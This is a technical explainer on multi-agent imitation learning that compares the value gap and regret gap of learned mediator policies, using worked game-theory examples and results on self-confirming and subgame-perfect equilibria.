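The learner reproduces the recordings perfectly and picks uniformly in states it has no data on. If agent 2 enters the contest, agent 1 now plays safe half the time and risky half the time, and agent 2 makes sure that the risky action pays −1. Agent 2's average reward per step is

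½ × 1 − ½ × 0.2 = 0.4

Over ten steps, agent 2 gains 4, whereas it would lose 2 by making the same move against the expert. The value gap is 0 and the regret gap is 4. Agent 1 obeys throughout but ends with −4 instead of 0, because every point that agent 2 gains comes from agent 1. The two-lane game does not involve this kind of harm.

In the three-part split, agent 2's gain of 4 is 6 − 2 + 0. Entering the contest is worth 6 more to agent 2 against the learner than against the expert. Agent 2 would lose 2 by entering against the expert, so it gains 4 by entering against the learner.

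If the learner plays the risky action with probability r, agent 2 gains 12r − 2 by entering. The learner's regret equals this gain when it is positive and is zero otherwise, so it is zero for r up to 1/6 and rises to 10 at r = 1. A cautious designer who wants to train agent 1 to play safe can't tell from the recordings which action is the safe one. In a twin game where the two actions swap roles, the expert would also tell agent 2 to stay out, and the recordings would be the same.

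Whatever the learner does in the contest, it plays the risky action at least half the time in one of the two games. If it plays one action with probability 0.7, for instance, agent 2 gains 6.4 in the game where that action is the risky one. Choosing uniformly limits the regret to 4 in both games, and every method that relies on these recordings alone has a regret of at least 4 in one of them. With n steps of contest instead of ten, this bound becomes 0.4n.

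### Unlimited data and known transitions

More recordings would not help in either contest game, because they would only show agent 2 staying out again. Freihaut and colleagues had already proved a similar result in May 2025, for learners that have unlimited data and know all the game's transitions. For any method of learning from fixed recordings, there is a zero-sum game in which the expected Nash gap is of order 1/(1 − γ), the factor that replaces H under discounting.

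The construction is a family of games, one for each action available to a player, with at least three actions in total. In every game, the expert's actions keep play on a path where both players earn 0. If either player deviates from the expert's action in the starting state, the game moves to a gate state, where each player has one action that the opponent can't exploit. If player 1 chooses any other action there, player 2 has a reply that leads to a state where player 1 loses 1 at every step from then on.

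The expert plays the safe action at the gate, but the recordings never show this because nobody leaves the path. Freihaut and colleagues argue that the games in the family look alike to the learner but differ in which action is safe, so the learner has to use the same policy at the gate in all of them. With three actions, a learner that always chooses the same one is wrong in two games out of three. If it randomises, the probability of an unsafe action still averages 2/3 over the three games, so it is 2/3 or more in at least one of them.

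Knowing the transitions doesn't help because each joint action at the gate leads to a different state. The learner knows which state follows each action, but none of those states appears in the recordings, and it doesn't know their rewards. In the two-lane game, the learner could use the transitions to find its way back to familiar states, but here no action at the gate leads back to them.

Freihaut and colleagues note that this reverses the usual situation in single-agent imitation, where a learner that knows the transitions can manage with fewer recordings. A single agent needs to stay close to the expert's path, and knowing the transitions helps it do so. But an opponent can force the game off that path, and the learner then needs to know what the expert would do next.

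The May and October games differ in how much a player loses by deviating. In the May game, a player who leaves the path against the expert still earns 0, so leaving is as good a response as staying. In the October game, agent 2 loses by entering the contest against the expert. This game was designed to show that recordings can be insufficient even if they include every state that an opponent could reach without losing anything against the expert. Freihaut and colleagues conclude that the recordings must also cover states that an opponent can reach only by taking a loss.

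### Discounting, and recordings without actions

The loss in the two-lane game would also arise without a fixed final step. Bergerault and colleagues adapt the result of Tang and colleagues to games that run forever with a discount factor γ, and state that a learner can match the expert's occupancy measure exactly and still have a Nash gap of order 1/(1 − γ). If the two lanes had no end, a successful deviation from the learner's policy would yield a reward of 1 in every step from the third onwards, for a discounted total of γ²/(1 − γ), or 8.1 with γ = 0.9. The policies in the two-lane game are deterministic, which leaves no randomness to correlate between the agents, so the result applies to the Nash gap as well as to regret under a mediator.

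Bergerault and colleagues also examine a weaker kind of imitation, in which the learner matches how often each state occurs but not which actions the agents take there. Such methods are attractive when a recording shows where the agents were but not what they did. However, these methods lose more than the ability to withstand deviations.

The example is a cooperative game with two players, two actions and three states, which starts in each state with equal probability. Every policy therefore visits all three states, so the recordings include every state, whereas s1 and the contest were missing from the earlier recordings. Under the expert policy, both players choose a1 in every state. This policy spends a third of the time in each state and gets an average reward of 2/3 per step. Under the learner's policy, player 1 chooses a1 and player 2 chooses a2. This policy also spends a third of the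 time in each state, but its average reward is −1 per step because players who choose different actions always get −1.

The difference doesn't show up in state frequencies, because different movements between states can produce the same frequencies. Two buses that circle the same three stops in opposite directions call at each stop equally often. If the rewards depended only on the stops, both buses would have the same value, but here the rewards depend on the moves, so their values can differ.

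With γ = 0.9, the expert's value is about 6.7 and the learner's is −10. Player 2 could recover the whole difference by switching to a1, so the Nash gap is at least 16.7, out of a possible 20. In general, the gap is at least (5/3)/(1 − γ).

Unlike in the two-lane game and the contests, the value gap here is as large as the regret gap. Players who obey the learner lose 16.7 compared with the expert even if nobody deviates, so measuring their rewards would reveal the problem. Recording the actions as well would close both gaps in this game, because every state occurs.

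## Does equal regret guarantee equal value?

Under a single known reward function, two policies can have equal regret but different values. Tang and colleagues show this with a coordination game that has one state and one step. Two agents each choose a1 or a2. Each agent gets 1 if both choose a1, 2 if both choose a2, and 0 if they choose differently.

Suppose the expert recommends a2 to both agents and the learner recommends a1 to both. Under either policy, an agent who disobeys alone gets 0, so both policies have zero regret and the regret gap is 0. But each agent earns 2 under the expert and 1 under the learner, so the value gap is 1. If the agents play the game H times, the value gap is H.

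The game also has an equilibrium in which each agent independently plays a1 with probability 2/3. Each action then has an expected payoff of 2/3, because a1 yields 1 with probability 2/3 and a2 yields 2 with probability 1/3. A learner with this policy also has zero regret, but its value gap is 4/3.

The problem does not arise in two-player zero-sum games, the setting of Freihaut and colleagues, if the expert is a Nash equilibrium. Under the learned policies, the first player's value is at least what she gets when the second player plays a best response to her policy, and at most what she gets when she plays a best response to his. The equilibrium value lies between the same two limits. The distance between them is the Nash gap, the sum of what each player could gain by switching to a best response. A learner with a Nash gap of 0.2 is therefore within 0.2 of the expert's value for each player.

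### Equal regret under every reward function

In any game, the learner's value equals the expert's if their regrets match under every reward function and against every possible deviation. Tang and colleagues state this condition as a largest regret gap of zero over all reward functions, which means the learner has no more regret than the expert under any of them.

The proof uses reward functions that penalise a single combination of state s and joint action a. Every agent gets −1 whenever the group takes a in s, and 0 otherwise. If all agents obey the learner σ, each one's value is −H · ρ_σ(s, a), where ρ_σ is the learner's occupancy measure. A deviating agent can avoid the penalty completely by never playing its own part of a in state s. It then earns 0, which is the most anyone can earn under this reward function. The learner's regret is therefore

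0 − (−H · ρ_σ(s, a)) = H · ρ_σ(s, a)

The expert's regret is H · ρ_E(s, a) for the same reason. Since the learner's regret can't exceed the expert's,

ρ_σ(s, a) ≤ ρ_E(s, a)

for every combination of state and joint action.

The condition gives only an inequality here, because it allows the learner to have less regret than the expert. The published proof omits the step from this inequality to an equality. Each occupancy measure sums to 1 over all combinations, so if the learner's were lower than the expert's for one combination, it would have to be higher for another, which the inequality rules out. The two occupancy measures are therefore equal, and every agent has the same value under both policies for any reward function.

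In the coordination game, a penalty when both agents play a1 gives the two policies different regrets. The learner's regret is then 1, because either agent could avoid the penalty by switching to a2, while the expert's regret is 0.

A reward of +1 for the chosen combination would not work in this proof, because the most a deviating agent could earn would then depend on what the policy recommends to the others. With a penalty, that maximum is 0 under both policies, so it cancels as it does for a single agent, and the regret gap equals the value gap.

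The argument also works approximately. If the regret gap is at most δ under every reward function, the learner's occupancy exceeds the expert's by at most δ/H for each combination of state and joint action. With N combinations and rewards between −1 and 1, each agent's value under the learner's policy is within 2Nδ of its value under the expert's. In a game with one state and four joint actions, a δ of 0.01 keeps every value within 0.08. The bound weakens quickly as the number of states and joint actions grows.

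### What "complete" requires

Tang and colleagues call a class of reward functions complete if it contains every function that assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each combination of state and joint action. A class of deviations is complete if it contains every possible deviation.

Equal regret does not guarantee equal value if the reward class contains only the true rewards of the coordination game, because the two equilibria have equal regret but different values. The guarantee can also fail if the class of deviations is too small. If the only "deviation" allowed is obeying, every policy has zero regret under every reward function, so policies have equal regret whatever their values.

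Tang and colleagues' proof requires much less than the completeness they describe as necessary. It needs only one penalty function for each combination of state and joint action and, for each penalty, one deviation that avoids it. For two drivers who each choose between two roads, four reward functions are enough.

With complete classes, equal regret guarantees equal value, but equal value under all reward functions can still leave a regret gap of H − 2, as in the two-lane game. With one known reward function, a policy can match the expert on either measure without matching it on the other.

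### Passing an equilibrium on to the learner

Even under one reward function, a small regret gap keeps the learner close to equilibrium if the expert is close to one. If the expert's regret is at most δ₁ and the regret gap is at most δ₂, then

R(σ) = R(σ_E) + [ R(σ) − R(σ_E) ] ≤ δ₁ + δ₂

so the learner is a (δ₁ + δ₂)-approximate correlated equilibrium. For example, if the old navigation service had a regret of 0.2 and the regret gap is 0.1, no driver can gain more than 0.3 by leaving the new service's recommendations.

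No such bound follows from a small value gap, as Tang and colleagues conclude from the two-lane game.

Equal regret does not guarantee equal value, because the learner may reach a different equilibrium from the expert. In the coordination game, δ₁ and δ₂ are both zero, yet every agent receives half the reward it would get under the expert's policy.

### The guarantee for one-shot games

In 2011, Waugh and colleagues proved a related guarantee for one-shot games. They treated a player's utility as a weighted sum of features such as travel time and fuel. Their guarantee is based on strong rationality, which requires the learner to have no more regret than the expert, whatever weights the players use.

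An observer can't check infinitely many weightings, so Waugh and colleagues turned the requirement into a finite set of linear conditions. For each deviation, the observer lists the average change in each feature, for instance three minutes saved and half a litre more fuel. The learner is strongly rational exactly when each of its lists is a weighted average of the expert's lists. This condition is sufficient because, for any weighting of the features, the gain from a deviation under the learner is then a weighted average of gains from deviations under the expert, and an average can't exceed the largest gain.

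Suppose the payoff is the only feature in the coordination game. Disobeying the expert changes an agent's payoff by −2, and obeying changes it by 0. Disobeying the learner changes the payoff by −1, the average of −2 and 0. The learner is therefore strongly rational, although both agents earn half as much as under the expert.

With the roles reversed, the learner earns both agents twice as much as the expert does but fails the test, because −2 is not an average of −1 and 0. It fails because the test allows negative weights, and an agent who dislikes payoff would gain 2 by disobeying this learner but only 1 by disobeying the expert. Waugh and colleagues also give a version for positive weights only, which this learner passes because the learner's changes may be lower than an average of the expert's.

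Equal regret does not guarantee equal value when the payoff is the only feature. If the features instead include a separate marker for each joint action, the weightings cover all the penalties in the proof by Tang and colleagues, so equal value follows.

Strong rationality is also necessary when the weights are unknown. By assumption, players prefer less regret, so if a learner has more regret than the expert under some weighting, players with those weights would rather keep the expert. A strongly rational learner is in equilibrium whenever the expert is, and this also holds for approximate equilibria. For two-player games with a constant total payoff, Waugh and colleagues prove that if the players demonstrated an ε-Nash equilibrium, each player's part of the learned policy, played independently, gives a 2ε-Nash equilibrium.

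They treat total reward as a separate goal because it can differ widely between correlated equilibria of the same game. To preserve it, they also require each player's average features to be the same under the learner and the expert. In the coordination game, this excludes the learner that recommends a1, whose average payoff is 1 instead of 2.

In one of their experiments, seven simulated drivers each choose among four routes home, which gives more than 16,000 possible outcomes. The demonstrated policy is approximately the correlated equilibrium with the highest total reward. The method based on strong rationality came close to its best prediction accuracy with 16 observations, while an estimate from the frequencies of outcomes needed about 10,000 to become more accurate. But the method could not learn the demonstrated policy exactly, because its conditions covered regret but not total reward.

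In another experiment, Waugh and colleagues matched both regret and average features to predict when six hotel chains would open or close hotels in 40 Texas counties. This method reduced prediction error by 6.3 per cent compared with a baseline that used only the frequencies of outcomes, while logistic regression reduced it by 2.6 per cent.

### Choosing between the two aims

Tang and colleagues consider the value gap a reasonable objective when the agents will follow instructions. For example, a company that controls its own delivery vans can set their routes without worrying that a van will deviate from its route.

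If agents can choose whether to follow a policy, its value describes what they would earn if they all did, which they may have no reason to do. Regret is then the better first test. Freihaut and colleagues add that an expert's policy in a game need not maximise anyone's reward, because it is stable as long as no agent gains by deviating.

A designer who knows the rewards should still measure both value and regret, because the learner in the coordination game would pass a test of regret alone and the learner in the repeated prisoner's dilemma would pass a test of value alone. A designer who doesn't know the rewards could in principle get equal value as well by aiming for equal regret under all reward functions, but this requires knowing what the expert would do after every deviation, which the recordings rarely show.

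### An expert with high regret

A learner that matches an expert's regret still has regret whenever the expert does. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an expert that recommends cooperation in both states has a regret of 20, and so does a learner that copies it.

Grim trigger would remove this regret, but it fails the test, which covers all reward functions. Suppose the only reward is 1 for each agent whenever both defect in the broken state. Under grim trigger, an agent who defects once collects 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 9. Under the expert, her partner keeps cooperating, so she gets nothing. Grim trigger's regret is therefore 9 higher than the expert's under these rewards. To improve on the expert, the designer has to know something about what the agents want.

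### Low regret with poor results

The expert in the two-lane game has zero regret and gives both agents the lowest total reward possible. Real traffic shows a milder form of the same problem. Monnot, Benita and Piliouras (2017), in *How bad is selfish routing in practice?*, studied thousands of Singapore students' daily trips between home and school. The typical student could have gained little by changing routes. Yet the researchers estimated that the empirical price of anarchy, the ratio of the actual total cost to the lowest achievable one, was between 1.11 and 1.22. A navigation service that copied these trips could have low regret and still leave total travel costs 11 to 22 per cent above the minimum.

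### Agents who deviate together

Regret measures how much one agent can gain by deviating alone, so a group may still gain by deviating together from a policy with zero regret. Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, illustrate this with a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

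The only policy with zero regret is mutual defection, because in every other outcome at least one agent would do better by switching to defection. But both agents would gain 0.4 by abandoning defection together, so no policy in this game is stable against both individual and joint deviations. Robert Aumann proposed this kind of stability in 1959 and called it "strong equilibrium". Under a later concept, coalition-proof equilibrium, only joint deviations that the group's members would stick to count, but such an equilibrium can fail to exist in games with three players.

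Liu and colleagues instead look for the policy that minimizes the largest average gain of any group. With their payoffs, this policy is a coin toss that tells one agent to cooperate and the other to defect. The agent told to cooperate could raise its reward from 0 to 0.2 by defecting, which is a gain of 0.1 averaged over both results of the toss. The pair could raise its average reward from 0.5 to 0.6 if both cooperated, also a gain of 0.1. Under mutual defection, the pair's average gain is 0.4.

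The coin toss also brings a large improvement in value for a small amount of regret. Liu and colleagues use the name "exploitability welfare frontier" for the highest total reward that a policy can achieve within a given limit on regret. In this game, the frontier, expressed as an average per agent, includes these points:

| Regret allowed | Highest average reward per agent | Policy |
|---|---|---|
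| 0 | 0.2 | Both defect |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | A coin toss decides who defects |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | Both cooperate |

A designer who requires zero regret gets 0.2 per agent. Accepting a regret of 0.1 raises this to 0.5, provided that the agents obey even though they could gain slightly by defecting.

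## How does game theory treat behaviour that is never observed?

Whether agents obey a policy depends partly on what they think would happen if they disobeyed. Game theorists were working on this problem in the 1960s. They define a strategy as a complete plan that fixes an action for every situation a player could face, including situations that the plan itself prevents. Two different strategies can therefore lead to the same play.

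### An empty threat

*Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 1999) analyses a small game that can be read as a story about two firms. An entrant decides whether to enter a market. If it enters, the incumbent decides whether to share the market or start a price war.

| | Entrant gets | Incumbent gets |
|---|---|---|
| Entrant stays out | 2 | 2 |
| Entrant enters, incumbent shares | 3 | 1 |
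| Entrant enters, incumbent fights | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the expert policy has the entrant stay out and the incumbent fight any entry. The entrant gets 2 by staying out and would get 0 by entering. The incumbent can't gain by changing its plan, because it never gets to act. The regret is therefore 0, and the policy is a Nash equilibrium. But the threat to fight isn't credible, because once the entrant is in the market, the incumbent gets 1 by sharing and 0 by fighting. An entrant that knows these payoffs should therefore expect the incumbent to share.

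The German economist Reinhard Selten introduced a stricter condition in 1965 to exclude such threats. A subgame is the rest of a game from some point on. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, whether or not play reaches it. Here the incumbent would share, so the entrant enters and the firms get 3 and 1.

In a Markov game, this amounts to requiring zero regret from every state, while the regret R(σ) counts only gains from the start. The incumbent's plan to fight has a regret of 1 when measured from the state after entry. If a price war gave the incumbent a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0, the threat would be credible, but the regret from the start would still be 0. A designer who knows only that the expert has zero regret from the start therefore can't tell whether its threats are credible.

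Selten's *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games* (1975) points out that subgame perfection cannot be detected in a game's normal form, the table of payoffs for every combination of complete strategies. Regret from the start can be calculated from that table alone, so it can't be used to detect subgame perfection either.

Two policies with equal regret can also respond differently to a mistake. If the incumbent fights entry with probability p, the entrant gains 3(1 − p) − 2 = 1 − 3p by entering, so the regret is zero for any p of at least 1/3. A learner that fights entry half the time therefore matches the expert in observed play, value and regret. But if the entrant enters by accident, both firms get 0 under the expert's policy, whereas the entrant averages 1.5 and the incumbent 0.5 under the learner's.

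Selten's 1975 paper introduces a stricter concept, now known as trembling-hand perfection, which requires a strategy to remain optimal when the other players make occasional mistakes. If the entrant enters by accident 1 per cent of the time, the incumbent's empty threat to fight lowers its expected payoff at the start of the game by 0.01 compared with planning to share.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

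An entrant that doesn't know the incumbent's payoffs may believe the threat and stay out for good. Fudenberg and Levine proposed a concept for such cases in *Self-confirming equilibrium* (1993). In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player still best responds to her beliefs, but they need to be correct only about what happens when play follows the equilibrium. The idea comes from learning, since players who repeat a game see what their opponents do but not what those opponents would have done in situations that never arose.

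Fudenberg and Levine (2009) illustrate this in *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* with a simplified model of tax policy. A government chooses high or low redistribution, and a representative citizen then decides whether to invest. Under low redistribution, she gets 2 on average if she invests and 1 if she doesn't. Under high redistribution, she gets 1 minus the cost of any investment, so she doesn't invest. The government's payoff equals hers, plus 0.5 for fairness if redistribution is high.

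High redistribution gives the government a payoff of 1.5. Low redistribution would give it 2, because the citizen would invest. But a government that believes the citizen wouldn't invest under either policy expects only 1 from low redistribution, so it keeps redistribution high. It then sees no investment, as it predicted, so it never tests its belief about low redistribution and gets no evidence that switching would gain it 0.5.

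Fudenberg and Levine call such a false belief a "superstition". They contrast it with mistakes that lead someone to try a bad policy. In their example, a peasant plants corn that yields four units, and a dictator takes all four in wartime and one in peacetime. An econometrician sees that high taxes bring in more and recommends them for every year. The peasant then stops planting, revenue falls to zero, and the dictator learns that the advice was wrong. A false belief that keeps people from trying something produces no such evidence, so it can last much longer.

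### When the outcome is also a Nash outcome

Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, as Koessler and Pahlke note. In two-player games, every self-confirming equilibrium also has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium if everyone in the same role shares the same beliefs and the players know the probabilities of any chance events. Fudenberg and Levine credit this second result to Pierpaolo Battigalli.

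We can see why by rewriting each player's plan for the unreached situations to match what the opponent believes. Play doesn't change, because nobody reaches those situations. The beliefs are now correct, so each player's actions are a best response to what the opponent would really do. In the tax game, the citizen's rewritten plan is to refuse to invest even under low redistribution. The result is a Nash equilibrium with the same outcome, although carrying out that plan would hurt her.

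This rewriting can fail with three players. Dekel and colleagues present a version of a game by Fudenberg and David Kreps, which one can picture as a dispute between two business partners. Partner 1 and then partner 2 may call in an arbitrator. If neither does, all three players get 1. If either does, the arbitrator awards 3 to one partner and 0 to the other, without knowing who called.

Suppose partner 1 believes that the arbitrator would favour partner 2, and partner 2 believes the opposite. Neither calls, so neither learns who is wrong. This is a self-confirming equilibrium, but no Nash equilibrium has the same outcome. If the arbitrator would favour partner 1 with probability q, then partner 1 would get 3q by calling and partner 2 would get 3(1 − q). For neither to gain, q would have to be both at most 1/3 and at least 2/3, which is impossible. At least one partner could gain 0.5 or more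 by calling, whatever the value of q.

If the arbitrator knew who had called, the plan "award everything to the other partner" would make both beliefs true, and the outcome would be a Nash outcome. Game theorists say that a game has observed deviators when players can always tell who left the expected path. *Self-confirming equilibrium (SCE)*, a set of slides on the 1993 paper, lists the conditions under which self-confirming outcomes in such games are Nash outcomes. Each role must have a single set of beliefs, and a player's uncertainty about one opponent must be independent of her uncertainty about another. According to the slides, the two concepts also coincide when everyone moves simultaneously, because those games have no unreached situations.

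The 1993 paper also claimed a result for games without observed deviators, provided that beliefs met a condition called consistency. *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample to this claim and proves the result under a stricter condition. Games with observed deviators automatically satisfy the stricter condition.

Players who know each other's payoffs can hold fewer false beliefs about each other. If the arbitrator always profits from favouring partner 2, both partners can work this out, and partner 2 will call. Dekel and colleagues build this reasoning into a narrower concept, rationalizable self-confirming equilibrium. They let a player stop relying on an opponent's known payoffs after that opponent makes an unexpected move, because the move may mean that the opponent wants something else.

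### An incentive that nobody has discovered

These papers are about players who learn from experience, and applying them to learned policies is an inference. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the learner that always recommends cooperation has a regret of 20. Suppose the agents know the expert's rule and assume the new mediator follows it. Each expects 30 from obeying and 14 from constant defection, so they obey. The game then stays in the clean state, and they see nothing that contradicts their belief.

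The agents are then in a self-confirming equilibrium. Rewriting the learner's recommendations to match the agents' beliefs turns the learner back into the expert, the Nash equilibrium with the same visible play. Regret measures what an agent could gain by deviating if she knew how everyone would respond. A learner with high regret may therefore work well for a long time, only because nobody has discovered what it would do after a deviation.

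How long the flaw stays hidden depends on how much an agent could lose by looking for it. If she thinks the mediator is the forgiving learner with probability w and the expert otherwise, her expected payoff from constant defection is 50w + 14(1 − w), which exceeds 30 only if w is above 4/9. An agent who expects to play many separate games under the same mediator needs less suspicion, because defecting throughout one game lowers her payoff by at most 16, and discovering the flaw would earn her an extra 20 in every later game.

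Fudenberg and Levine likewise expect patient players to experiment more. Such players learn what happens one step off the usual path, but false beliefs about play two or more steps off it can persist no matter how patient they are. By the same reasoning, a flaw that appears only after two deviations in a row could stay hidden longer than one that appears after a single defection.

Koessler and Pahlke point out that when feedback is coarse, many beliefs about others' behaviour may fit what a person sees. A driver who sees only her own travel time, for example, may learn little about where the service sent everyone else. But a designer can't count on drivers staying ignorant, because one driver who discovers a profitable deviation can tell the others.

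People in laboratory games leave gains undiscovered. Fudenberg and Levine distinguish "knowing losses", which a player could recognise from what she observes, from "unknowing losses", which she could discover only by trying something else. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Fudenberg and Levine found that proposers' unknowing losses were three to five times as large as the knowing losses of players who turned down ungenerous offers.

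In the centipede game, players take turns to stop or continue, and their combined payoff doubles each time they continue. Players who stopped too soon unknowingly lost seven times as much as those who gave money away at the end. These subjects had little chance to learn, however. Fudenberg and Levine note that subjects in ultimatum experiments typically play only about ten times, and that they would need several trials to estimate how often people reject a particular offer. Agents who use a learned policy every day would have far more chances to learn.

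### Asking for the whole strategy

Economists who study the repeated prisoner's dilemma in the laboratory face the same problem as a learner when their subjects only ever cooperate. Romero and Rosokha (2023) describe two general approaches, inferring people's strategies from their actions and eliciting them directly, and trace the second to a 1967 paper by Selten.

A direct question can reach situations that play never does. If a strategy depends only on what happened in the previous round, five answers describe it completely, and there are 2⁵ = 32 possible plans. The three strategies that Dal Bó and Fréchette found to make up the majority of their subjects' choices would give these answers:

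| Situation | Always defect | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Both cooperated | defect | cooperate | cooperate |
| Only the other player defected | defect | defect | defect |
| Only I defected | defect | defect | cooperate |
| Both defected | defect | defect | defect |

Grim trigger and tit-for-tat differ only in how a player responds when an opponent who has defected returns to cooperation while being punished. The player resumes cooperating under tit-for-tat but keeps defecting under grim trigger. An observer would see this difference only if the opponent actually defected and then returned to cooperation.

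Dal Bó and Fréchette elicited strategies in games where subjects could see each other's past actions, and found that the strategies subjects chose varied systematically with the parameters of the game. A subject's plan for punishing defection in one game therefore may not predict what she would do in another, even if she cooperates in both. Elicitation can reveal a punishment that no one has triggered, which inference from actions cannot. A learner could similarly ask an expert what it would recommend in states missing from the recordings.

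Other experiments ask subjects what they believe about their opponents. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* asked subjects to predict the other player's action in each round, and used these predictions to infer which strategies the subjects expected. Subjects who played different strategies held different beliefs, and most strategies made sense given those beliefs. However, subjects tended to underestimate how often others used less cooperative strategies.

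Whether agents obey the learner that always recommends cooperation depends on what they expect to happen after a defection, which they have never seen. If they expect punishment, they will keep obeying, even though the learner would never punish them. The observers in *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data* tended to assume punishment when a record was ambiguous.

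## When is copying the visible behaviour enough to keep regret low?

Perfect copying closes the value gap, but real learners make small errors, so the size of the gap depends on how much harm each error does. Tang and colleagues extend two known results for single agents to groups. Joint behavioural cloning trains one policy to predict the group's joint action. Joint inverse reinforcement learning treats the group as a single agent and compares its simulated play with the recordings.

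### What imitation achieves for value

For cloning, let ε be the average distance between the learner's and the expert's action probabilities in the states the expert visits. The distance in a state is 0 if the two policies are identical there and 1 if they have no joint action in common. An ε of 0.001 roughly means that the learner departs from the expert's choice once in a thousand steps.

In a game of H steps, the learner therefore departs from the expert at some point with probability at most εH. After that, the group may be in a state that the recordings lack, and the learner may never find its way back. A departure costs at most 2H, the whole range of an agent's total reward. The expected loss is then at most

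εH · 2H = 2εH²

Tang and colleagues state this as a bound of order εH², following a 2010 analysis by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell, and note that some games reach it. Ignoring constants, the bound is 0.4 when ε = 0.001 and H = 20, and doubling the length of the game quadruples it.

For joint inverse reinforcement learning, the bound is of order εH, which is 0.02 with the same numbers. The learner runs its own policy during training, so the consequences of its mistakes show up in simulated play. If one mistake changed the group's behaviour for the rest of the game, simulated play would look very different from the recordings, and training would continue.

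However, ε measures a different error in each bound. In inverse reinforcement learning, it is the largest difference in average reward per step between expert and learner under any reward function in the class. If the true rewards belong to the class, multiplying ε by H gives the bound. An ε of 0.001 is a stronger result here than in cloning, because it already includes the effects of every mistake.

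### The price of a deviation

To bound regret, Tang and colleagues need two more numbers. The first is β, the lowest frequency with which the expert visits any state. If β is positive, the recordings have full coverage, and with enough recordings the learner will see every state. The frequencies add up to 1, so β is at most 1 divided by the number of states.

The second number, u, measures recoverability. Suppose one agent deviates in a fixed way while the others follow the expert. We change the group's joint action at a single step, then let play continue as before. The number u bounds how much this change can raise or lower the deviating agent's expected total reward. It is small when mistakes have minor effects, such as a wrong turn that delays a driver by two minutes. Tang and colleagues give a car crash as an example of a mistake from which even the expert could not recover, and in the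 worst case u is of order H.

The bound on regret follows in three steps. Write d(s) for the frequency with which the expert visits state s, and ℓ(s) for the distance between learner and expert there. The average of ℓ over the recordings is at most ε, and no term in it is negative, so for every state

d(s) · ℓ(s) ≤ ε, and therefore ℓ(s) ≤ ε/β

The learner's error is therefore at most ε/β in any state a deviating agent can reach. The deviation can't increase this error, because applying the same rule to two sets of recommendations never makes them more different.

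The second step is to add up the effects of the learner's departures from the expert. Each departure changes the deviating agent's total by at most u, and the learner may depart at any of H steps. The agent's earnings from deviating from the learner therefore differ from its earnings from the same deviation from the expert by at most the order of εuH/β.

Finally, recall that the regret gap is at most the largest difference of this kind plus the value gap. The value gap has the same bound, because obeying counts as a deviation, so

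R(σ) − R(σ_E) is at most of order εuH/β

With ε = 0.001, u = 2, H = 20 and β = 0.001, the regret bound is 40. Regret in a game of 20 steps can't exceed 40 anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. The value bound for the same cloned policy was 0.4, and the designer would have to reduce ε to 0.00001 to get the regret bound that low.

### A rare state with a large effect

An original example shows that regret can come close to the bound of 40. At each step, agent 1 chooses whether to spend the next step in a state called "main" or one called "side". It gets −1 for every step in main. In side, it gets 1 if agent 2 helps and −1 otherwise. Agent 2 always gets 0. The game starts in main and lasts 20 steps.

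The expert sends agent 1 to the side state so rarely that it makes up 0.001 of all steps, and it never tells agent 2 to help. The learner copies the expert except that it always tells agent 2 to help in side. It is completely wrong in that one state, so its average error is 0.001. The value of u is 2 because agent 1 gets −1 everywhere under the expert, and the only change that would affect its total is one step of help, which adds 2.

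| Total for agent 1 | Expert | Learner |
|---|---|---|
| Both obey | −20 | −19.96 |
| Agent 1 goes to side and stays there | −20 | 18 |

The learner's regret is 37.96 and the expert's is 0. The value gap is 0, since agent 1 does slightly better under the learner and agent 2 gets the same. Unlike in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the recordings contain the state where the learner goes wrong, but so rarely that the error barely shows in an average over all recordings.

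Tang and colleagues also give a lower bound of order εuH/β for cloning, using a variant of the two-lane game in which the expert occasionally visits s1. Their proof seems to justify a bound smaller by a factor of H. The expert visits s1 with probability 2β, but only at one step, so its average frequency over the game is 2β/H, which is less than the assumed β when the game has more than two steps. If β is set to the game's actual coverage, the bound is of order εu/β. The example with main and side does support the factor H, because agent 1 can stay in the badly copied state and collect the extra reward at every step.

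For joint inverse reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues prove an upper bound on regret of the same order as for cloning, and a matching lower bound from the same game. The method loses the advantage it has for value because simulated agents obey during training. In the example, they would spend only one step in a thousand in the state "side", and the learner's occupancy measure would differ from the expert's by a total of 0.002. Tang and colleagues' algorithm MALICE avoids the factor 1/β by giving more weight to recordings of states that a deviating agent would visit.

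### Counting only the states that matter

β depends on the rarest state, even if no agent would ever gain by going there. In their May 2025 paper on two-player zero-sum games, Freihaut and colleagues replace it with a measure of the states that a player would visit when exploiting the learner.

C, which Freihaut and colleagues call the single policy deviation concentrability coefficient, is the sum of two ratios, one for each player. The first player's ratio comes from a match in which she plays her best response to the second player's learned policy, but the second player follows his expert policy. Each state's frequency in this match is divided by its frequency in the recordings, and the largest result is her ratio. The second player's ratio is calculated the same way. In the example with main and side, the first player's best response to the learner spends 19 of the 20 steps in side, so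 the ratio for side is 0.95/0.001 = 950. No ratio can exceed 1/β, and a rare state that no best response visits does not increase C.

The calculation uses the expert as the opponent because the proof compares what a player earns with her best response against the learned opponent and against the expert. The difference depends on how badly cloning copied the opponent in the states reached when her best response plays the expert. The recordings give only the average error in the expert's own states, so the proof multiplies that error by the largest ratio.

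For N recordings, S states and at most A actions per player, Freihaut and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the Nash gap of the cloned policies is at most

C · 8/(1 − γ)² · √( S · A · log²(2S/δ) / N )

Here the Nash gap is the sum of both players' gains. N is under a square root, so halving the gap takes four times as many recordings. Doubling C also quadruples the number needed. (A summary table in the paper omits this square.)

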